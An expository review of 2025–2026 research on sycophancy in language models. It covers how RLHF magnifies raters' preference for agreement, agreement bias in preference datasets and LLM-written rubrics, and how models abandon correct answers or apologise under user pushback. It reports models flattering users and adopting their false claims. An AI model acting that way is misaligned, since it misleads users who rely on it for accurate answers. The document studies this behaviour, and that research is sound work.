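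A preference for agreement might be too weak to matter unless training magnifies it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when this would happen under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

Suppose a user writes, "Mercury is the hottest planet, so why is it so hot?" One possible reply accepts this and explains why. Another points out that Venus is hotter. Raters compare the two replies and choose the agreeing one with probability P. A standard reward model learns scores whose difference matches the log-odds of that choice:

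R(agree) − R(correct) = log(P ÷ (1 − P))

If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the agreeing reply scores about 0.41 higher.

Next, the developer trains the assistant to earn a high score without moving too far from the model it started as. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βR) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. When there are only two possible replies, this gives

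new odds of agreeing = old odds × (P ÷ (1 − P))^β

The table shows what happens if raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time.

| Strength of training (β) | Model that starts by agreeing 20% of the time | Model that starts by agreeing 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 65% | 7.1% |

With strong training, the first model goes from correcting the user four times in five to agreeing about two times in three, which is more often than the raters chose agreement. The second model changes much less because it rarely produces an agreeing reply for the training to reinforce. A model that consistently gives the correct answer before training is therefore less likely to shift toward agreement.

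A model can word an agreement or a correction in many ways, and raters like some wordings more than others. Shapira and colleagues show that gentle training increases agreement if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under the standard reward model, this happens when the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, averaged across all pairs of agreeing and correcting replies, are above zero.

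Raters choosing agreement more often than not doesn't quite guarantee that training will make a model agree more. Suppose a model has one way to agree and ten equally likely ways to correct the user. Raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time over nine of the corrections, but only 10% of the time over the tenth, exceptionally clear one. They choose agreement in 50.5% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are (9 × 0.20 − 2.20) ÷ 10, or −0.04, so gentle training makes the model agree slightly less.

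Strong training depends more on the highest-scoring replies, so it can increase agreement even when weak training reduces it. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing replies score −0.5, and the remaining agreeing reply is charming enough to score 2. The agreeing replies average −0.25. A model that starts by agreeing 20% of the time will agree 19.6% of the time after weak training (β = 0.5), but 59% of the time after strong training (β = 2). A developer who saw no increase in sycophancy after a little training could still get a large increase by continuing.

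Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the assistant's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On the rest, the correcting replies generally scored higher.

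The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This supports the prediction that optimisation magnifies whatever preference the reward model already has. It is weaker evidence about where that preference came from, because the experiment didn't trace the scores back to the raters' choices.

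### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βR) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ the same average over its correcting replies. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1 ÷ β) × log(m₁ ÷ m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with two replies, λ is 0.41 at any strength of training. It cancels the raters' preference exactly, and the first model still agrees 20% of the time. In the example with the charming reply, λ is 0.88 when β is 2. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it from agreeing more than it did at the start.

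The correction leaves the original 20% sycophancy in place, so a developer who wanted less would need a larger penalty. Calculating a separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so the researchers suggest a single penalty for all false beliefs, which keeps agreement steady only on average.

They haven't trained a model this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among several candidate replies. The hardest part is probably recognising agreement reliably, because a model trained with this penalty could learn to build on the user's mistake without saying "you're right".

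The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to argue with users who are correct.

### How often raters prefer agreement

The same distinction matters when researchers look for sycophancy in preference data, because raters who choose an agreeing response may simply be choosing the right answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study of three large datasets. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between two models' responses. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values, people in five countries choose among four responses.

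A language model graded each response from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit validation) and judged whether the claim was valid. Its verdict on whether a response agreed inappropriately matched that of most human labellers in 92% of 299 test examples. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

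| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred response was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall gap, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
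| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the 60% in the Mercury example, but it covers true claims as well as false ones. The preference was often strong when agreement was warranted, as with valid factual claims.

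This is evidence against the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. But in Chatbot Arena the gap was larger for invalid moral and interpersonal claims than for valid factual ones. People make that kind of invalid claim when they describe a quarrel and leave out their own part, and Cheng and colleagues' participants also approved of models that took their side. Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly the other way, so a preference for unwarranted agreement isn't inevitable.

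Shapira and colleagues expect more bias in datasets where the people who ask the questions also rate the answers, because they are likely to believe the mistakes in their own questions. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, which fits the +23.4. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and raters, and HH-RLHF has the largest overall gap, so comparing them is a poor test of the idea.

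The stakes didn't have a consistent effect either. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. In general, raters preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear a different view.

These gaps are correlations, and the more agreeable responses may also have been clearer or more complete. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the data to see what it would learn. They point out that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and then reward agreement with users who are wrong.

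### Automated judges and user profiles

Developers who replace human raters with a language model can reintroduce the same bias through the instructions they give it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that validate the user's views and penalised those that challenge them.

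Researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to affect how often a model agrees inappropriately, and wrote two rubrics for each, one that emphasised the value and one that favoured its opposite. They used each rubric to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, compared with 37.89% for a neutral rubric and 36.93% for the opposite rubrics. The difference between the emphasised and opposite rubrics was 2.95 points.

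The difference was small but had the same sign for all 20 values. It grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000, so longer training might have increased it further. But the researchers had looked for values that would produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The result shows that a well-meant description of a good answer can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens by accident.

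Giving a model information about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user, followed by a message from that user that invited inappropriate agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

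The models received these profiles after training, so the 6.97 points don't measure how strongly raters rewarded agreement. Preference training may have taught the models to cater to whatever they can infer about a user, but the experiment didn't compare them with versions without that training.

The models also agreed inappropriately more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Without a profile, they did so for 34.2% of messages from these users and 14.0% of messages from those who seemed most open to it.

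### Agreement and confidence in the same answer

Human approval rewards agreement, but how strongly depends heavily on the question and on who is judging. The reward is strong for some personal and moral disputes and close to zero in Community Alignment. Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect if training optimises strongly enough for approval and the model's initial answers are uncertain. But public reward models favoured true answers on most of the factual questions that Shapira and colleagues tested, so approval often discourages sycophancy too.

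None of these studies varied how sure a response sounded while keeping its agreement with the user fixed. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues changed how warm and human-like a response was, but not how certain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader gave its highest score to explicit validation, and "you're absolutely right" is both more agreeable and more confident than "you may have a point". Raters also tend to dislike hedging, so some of the preference for agreement could be a preference for confidence.

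An experimenter could separate raters' preference for agreement from their preference for confidence by showing them four replies to the same false claim: a confident agreement, a hedged agreement, a confident correction and a hedged correction. If the two preferences add up, the confident agreement will score highest. But people may find a correction easier to accept when it comes with some doubt, as in "I think it may actually be Venus". If so, training on their approval would teach a model to sound certain when it agrees with a user's mistake and doubtful when it corrects one.

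## What trained models do when a user disagrees

Users who object to a model's answer are sometimes right, so a model that never changed its answer would leave some errors uncorrected. To judge how well models handle disagreement, we need a standard for how much an objection should change their answers.

### How far an objection should move a model

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A model picks one, and a user who is right about 70% of such questions picks the other. If the model and the user make mistakes independently, the model can combine the two opinions by multiplying their odds.

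A model with a 90% chance of being right starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its answer. The objection counts against that answer by 7 to 3, which lowers the odds to 27 to 7, or about 79%. The model should lower its confidence slightly but keep its answer. A model with a 60% chance of being right starts with odds of 6 to 4, and the same objection lowers them to 18 to 28, or about 39%, so it should accept the user's answer.

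| Chance the model is right before the objection | Chance after it | Better answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 39% | The user's |
| 70% | 50% | Neither |
| 80% | 63% | The model's |
| 90% | 79% | The model's |
| 99% | 98% | The model's |

Suppose that a model is 90% sure of its answers but only 60% of them are right. When a user disagrees, its confidence will fall to 79% and it will keep its answer, although the user is right 61% of the time. A calibrated model that was 90% sure would be right to do the same, so the mistake comes from the model's initial confidence. Underconfidence causes the opposite mistake. A model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% sure would switch to the user's answer, which would be right only 21% of the time.

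A real assistant has to guess how accurate the user is, and it often can't assume that the user's judgment is independent of its own. A user's disagreement adds little new evidence if she got her answer from a website that the model also trained on, and it adds none if she types "Are you sure?" after every reply.

### Confidence before and after criticism

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared real models with this kind of calculation. The researchers asked models about the latitudes of cities, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They then told each model about a second language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They said the second model had picked the same option or the opposite one, or they withheld its choice. The second model was invented, so the researchers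 could control its advice. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the first model gave the two options, not from anything it said.

The model could see its own first answer in half of the trials, and the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half. Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, even though this gave the model no new information about the city.

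The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed, whereas people usually underuse advice. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they think the combination explains why a model can seem stubborn in one exchange and easily shaken in the next.

### Firmness, push and flips

A model may keep its answer because it gives the user's claim little weight, or because its initial confidence was too high for the claim to change the answer. Yao and colleagues separated these explanations by testing 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B."

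The researchers recorded the probability of each option. *Firmness* is the lead of the model's own answer over a rival before anyone objects:

firmness = log(probability of own answer ÷ probability of rival)

The *push* is how much someone's claim reduces that lead. The answer can flip to the rival only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. Here is what a push of 1.5 does to two imaginary models.

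| Own answer and rival | Firmness | Lead after the push | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 20% | 1.10 | −0.40 | Flips, with the rival ahead by 1.5 to 1 |
| 95% and 2% | 3.86 | 2.36 | Holds, still ahead by about 11 to 1 |

Someone who only counted flips would conclude that the second model was better at resisting influence, although the claim moved both models equally.

Yao and colleagues found that post-training (everything developers do after pretraining) increased firmness by a factor of two to twenty. Accuracy rose much less, by a few points on three of the datasets and by up to 17 on the fourth. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the released models typically gave their own answer a probability of at least 89% but were right only 57–71% of the time. These figures suggest considerable overconfidence, although the researchers set out to measure firmness,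 not calibration.

Within each model, the effect of a user's claim differed by a factor of two or three at most between loosely and firmly held answers, while the answer's lead grew several times over. Post-trained models therefore flipped less often than their base models when the claim came with the question because their answers had larger leads, not because the claim affected them less. These larger leads also make the models less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the user is right.

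Some deference to claims comes from pretraining. Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than others, and the released model ranked them in the same order in 196 of 200 comparisons. But much of the claims' effect had little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B, even though it doesn't endorse any option.

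### Bare objections and named alternatives

Yao and colleagues also sent messages after the model had answered, which is closer to a real disagreement. Some messages only expressed doubt, and others named a wrong option. The two kinds had different effects, so a single figure for how often models give way would be misleading.

| | Bare objection | Named alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-trained models, all correct answers | More than their base models at every level of firmness | Flipped 61–100% |
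| Post-trained models, firmest fifth of correct answers | Dropped 6–52% | Flipped from about a quarter (Qwen2.5) to all (OLMo 2) |
| Base models, firmest fifth of correct answers | Dropped almost none | Flipped none (Mistral) to about half (Llama 3.1) |

When a user objected without naming an alternative, released models dropped more than half of their most loosely held answers, and every post-trained model dropped a smaller share of its firm answers than of its loose ones. When the user did name an alternative, Qwen2.5 was still less likely to give up firm answers, but OLMo 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave them up about as often as loose ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would need more of it to give up a firm answer.

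When a question has four options, a user who names a different answer should change a model's probabilities more than one who only says the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives A 50%, B 20%, and C and D 15% each. A user who objects to 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones says that A is wrong. A falls to 30% and B rises to 28%, so A is still the best guess, though the model should be much less sure of it. Now suppose the user instead says the answer is B, and that she is right 70% of the time, with her errors spread evenly over the other options. B rises to 64%, and the model should switch. But if the model had initially given A 95% and B 2%, A would remain well ahead. Most of the post-trained models switched in both kinds of case.

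Post-trained models also followed the same sentence, "I think the answer is B", far more often when it came after their answer (61–100% of questions) than when it came with the question (12–52%). This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a visible first answer makes a model less likely to change that answer. Kumaran and colleagues, who reported that finding, gave the same advice to models that could and couldn't see their answers, whereas Yao and colleagues compared a claim made before the answer with one made after it. Seeing its earlier answer could make a model less likely to change it, even if the model also treats a user's disagreement as an instruction to change it.

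Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested how user disagreement affects the mistakes of open models such as Qwen2.5-7B on questions with short free-text answers. When the user supplied an answer, the models tended to adopt it whether it was right or wrong. When the user only said "I think that's wrong", the models dropped some correct answers but corrected almost none of their errors.

Those errors were very persistent. Tran tested 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept after one request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them, and neither a new chat nor permission to abstain corrected any. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it 75–95% of the time, depending on the wording. Users of such a model therefore get a better answer mainly when they already know it, and asking "Are you sure?" to prompt a careful check may do more harm than good.

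### Where capitulation comes from

Yao and colleagues found that capitulation already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training, which suggests that human approval of agreement isn't its only cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned model gave way to bare objections more than any later version, and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced capitulation. In OLMo 2, capitulation grew through fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage. Approval may still have influenced the fine-tuning examples, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

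Blank and colleagues found a similar difference between model families in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They challenged correct answers to 1,000 questions with eleven objections, none of which named an alternative answer. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through the final stage of reinforcement learning. In the official Tülu 3 models, DPO slightly reduced the rate.

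The difference seems to depend on which models wrote the training responses. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to capitulate. Training only on these pairs produced a capitulation rate of 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected responses produced a rate of 0.6%. When the researchers used the same two models to rewrite Tülu 3's preference data, its capitulation rate more than doubled.

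The responses looked harmless. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and none showed a model giving in to a mistaken user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' explanation, that training magnifies a preference for agreement in the data, therefore doesn't fit this case. OLMo 3 apparently picked up the tendency to give in from many small differences between the two models' writing. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the tendency. Human approval might have made Qwen3-32B prone to giving in, but Blank and colleagues did not study how that model came to do so.

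Two other papers from 2026 compared base models with their post-trained versions and seem to contradict each other. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added seven kinds of misleading cue to questions, including a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant argument and a fabricated earlier reply. Llama 3.1's base model followed a cue to a wrong answer 11 times, and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5's base model followed more cues than its post-trained version. In OLMo 2, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

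De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that post-training usually made models less likely to abandon a correct answer under social pressure. They tested 56 open models, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, with two-option questions and 13 kinds of pressure. On questions that both versions of a model originally got right, the base models switched to the wrong answer 23.3% of the time and the post-trained ones 16.3%.

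Their explanation resembles Yao and colleagues'. Post-training increased the right answer's lead by a median of 10.75 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds in its favour by more than 40,000. Pressure also moved the post-trained models further than the base models, but relative to their much larger range of leads, the post-trained models were neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to push. Above 7 billion parameters, post-trained models were usually more robust than their base models, but smaller models showed no consistent benefit and some became much worse.

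Neither paper measured capitulation in conversation, so neither contradicts Yao and colleagues' finding that post-training introduces capitulation to objections that give no reason. Gupta and colleagues left out the "Are you sure?" test because it didn't fit their single-letter format, and De Marez and colleagues put all the pressure in the original prompt.

The studies disagree about claims that come with the question. Yao and colleagues and De Marez and colleagues both found that post-trained models flipped less than their base models, but Gupta and colleagues' results conflict with this. The wider range of cues that Gupta and colleagues used can't fully explain the conflict, because Llama's base model flipped only 11 times across all of them, including suggested answers. The way the researchers prompted the base models may also matter, since a base model continues a text and may not treat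 a chat-style prompt as a question to answer, but no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

A model that gives in to users can also be stubborn. One of Gupta and colleagues' cues presented a wrong answer as OLMo 2's own earlier reply, and the post-trained model stuck with it about 99% of the time. But in Yao and colleagues' experiment, OLMo 2 gave up every one of its firmest correct answers when a user named an alternative. In both cases, the model went along with an answer already in the conversation.

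### Calibration and resistance to pressure

De Marez and colleagues point out that reducing a model's overconfidence could make it easier to mislead. A large lead protects a model from a misleading user, but training that reduces overconfidence, such as Leng and colleagues' corrected rewards, may shrink that lead. The model's accuracy and calibration scores might not change, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the problem.

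Whether this would be harmful depends on which leads shrink. In the two-option example, a model that is right 60% of the time should give way to a user who is right 70% of the time, so reducing its false confidence would improve its answers. But if the training shrank every lead by the same proportion, it would also make the model more likely to give up answers that warranted confidence. De Marez and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

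A similar problem affects training against sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately counts the times a model drops a correct answer although the user has offered no new information and the times it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Training that discourages both would reduce the flip rate but also make the model worse at learning from its users.

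Conversely, training a model to agree could damage its calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The reward was 1 point for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. Sahoo then measured the model's calibration on 1,000 exam questions.

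| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.6% | 9.7 points |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 9.9 points |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 54.9% | 10.3 points |

The differences in calibration were not statistically significant (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against the one fine-tuned on correct answers), so the collapse in the paper's title is only a prediction about stronger training. The training may have been too brief to change the model much. Before training, the model corrected the planted mistake in two of three sampled prompts. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the reward encouraged confident wording as well as agreement. Sahoo also measured the probabilities of the four answer letters, which can stay calibrated while the model's wording becomes more confident.

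### Apologising and keeping the answer

Most of these experiments used small open models that answered with a single letter. A commercial assistant writes a full reply and can sound as if it agrees with the user without changing its answer.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models, including seven they class as frontier models, reply when a user disagrees. The models answered factual questions, gave explanations and offered advice in seven fields, such as health, law and history. The researchers then challenged the answers with prepared messages that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false." Another language model labelled the 32,340 resulting replies.

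When users disagreed, models validated them in 85% of replies, for instance by apologising or praising the objection, but kept their original claim in 65%. They softened the claim in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. An apology was a poor sign that a model had changed its mind, since models kept their original claim in 59% of replies with an apology and 68% of those without. Models apologised more often when the objection was stronger, in 22.5% of replies to mild objections and 42.4% of replies to strong ones.

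GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B did in 40%. Size doesn't explain the whole range, because Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, abandoned its claim in only about 1.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers placed in the frontier group, kept its claims much less often than average, as did two small open models.

The models were usually right to keep a claim on the factual questions, because about 96% of their first answers were correct. Explanations and advice have no such check. The models referred users to an outside authority in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice. These referrals could be a retreat under pressure or a sensible suggestion to see a doctor or lawyer. The finer labels are also uncertain, since two human annotators often disagreed about whether a model had kept a claim or softened it.

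### Pushback on more recent models

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Much of the study used 240 short stories, and the models judged whether what the narrator did was wrong. After a model answered, the researchers either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the answer without giving an opinion. Because models sometimes change their answers when nobody has objected, they compared each reply with one from an otherwise identical conversation without the objection.

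The table shows how many percentage points each message added to the rate at which four of the models changed their verdict.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Of the four models, GPT-5 mini was the most sycophantic in the opinion tests, while Haiku 4.5 was the most sycophantic in the dispute tests. Across ten of the models, the two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.01). Neither kind of pressure shifted Claude Opus 5's answers, even on stories where it gave different answers when asked repeatedly.

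The other models moved much more on such divided cases, as expected from the distinction between firmness and push. Sonnet 5's rate of change rose by 91.7 points on the ten stories it was least settled about, and by 17.5 points even on stories where it had given the same verdict all 21 times.

The stories have no agreed right answers, so a change of verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. When the researchers started the conversation with a verdict that the model gave only occasionally, it tended to return to its usual one after almost any reply from the user. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where changes can be scored as right or wrong. One model reworked the problem and corrected its errors, while another dropped correct answers without showing any new calculation, and a single flip rate would count both as changed answers.

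Models that reason at length before answering can also give in. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of models' answers, while insisting on a false alternative changed 15–34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scored highest on the questions without pressure, gave up correct judgements in 18% of trials.

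### How sure models sound after changing their answer

Multiple-choice tests can make confident capitulation look more common than it is. A model that has lost confidence in its answer must still pick a letter, and the letter doesn't show that doubt. When Alnasser and colleagues studied free-form replies, models abandoned a claim about ten times as often as they replaced it with another. Abandoning a claim isn't confident capitulation, because the model gives no new answer to be confident about.

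*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested models by showing them wrong answers attributed to peers. When a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, it assigned the new answer an average probability of 0.92, and more than 0.9 in 77.1% of cases. This is consistent with models giving in confidently, but users don't see these probabilities, and the pressure came from peers rather than a user's objection.

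*The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports AI agents' stated confidence before and after they received an outside claim. When they had little means of checking the claim, their confidence rose by an average of 29 points where they changed their answer and 11 points where they kept it. Adopting someone else's answer evidently made the agents surer, but they rarely gave up a correct answer to do so, and most of the changes were from one wrong value to the false value in the claim. The analysis was exploratory, and the agents weren't responding to an objection.

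Tran came closest to directly testing whether models sound confident when they give in to a user, by recording several measures of confidence before and after the user's challenge. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user had supplied the right answer and accuracy was rising. This is some evidence that Qwen2.5-7B, at least, doesn't sound confident when it gives in. But the average for each kind of message combines answers that changed with answers that stayed the same, so it doesn't show the model's stated confidence after it changed its answer.

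The other measures did not match the stated confidence. The probability of the answer's wording often rose on the same turns. Tran also asked the model whether its answer was true. When the model had replaced a correct answer with the user's wrong one, the probability that it replied "true" fell by an average of 0.85. A model can therefore adopt a user's wrong answer fluently and still label it false when asked about it separately.

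None of these studies measures how often a model drops a correct answer because a user objects and then states the new answer just as confidently. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) already uses a suitable method, in which models give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer while someone tries to persuade them. Researchers would need to compare the scores before and after each reversal, and have people rate how confident the replies sound, because users usually see only the words.
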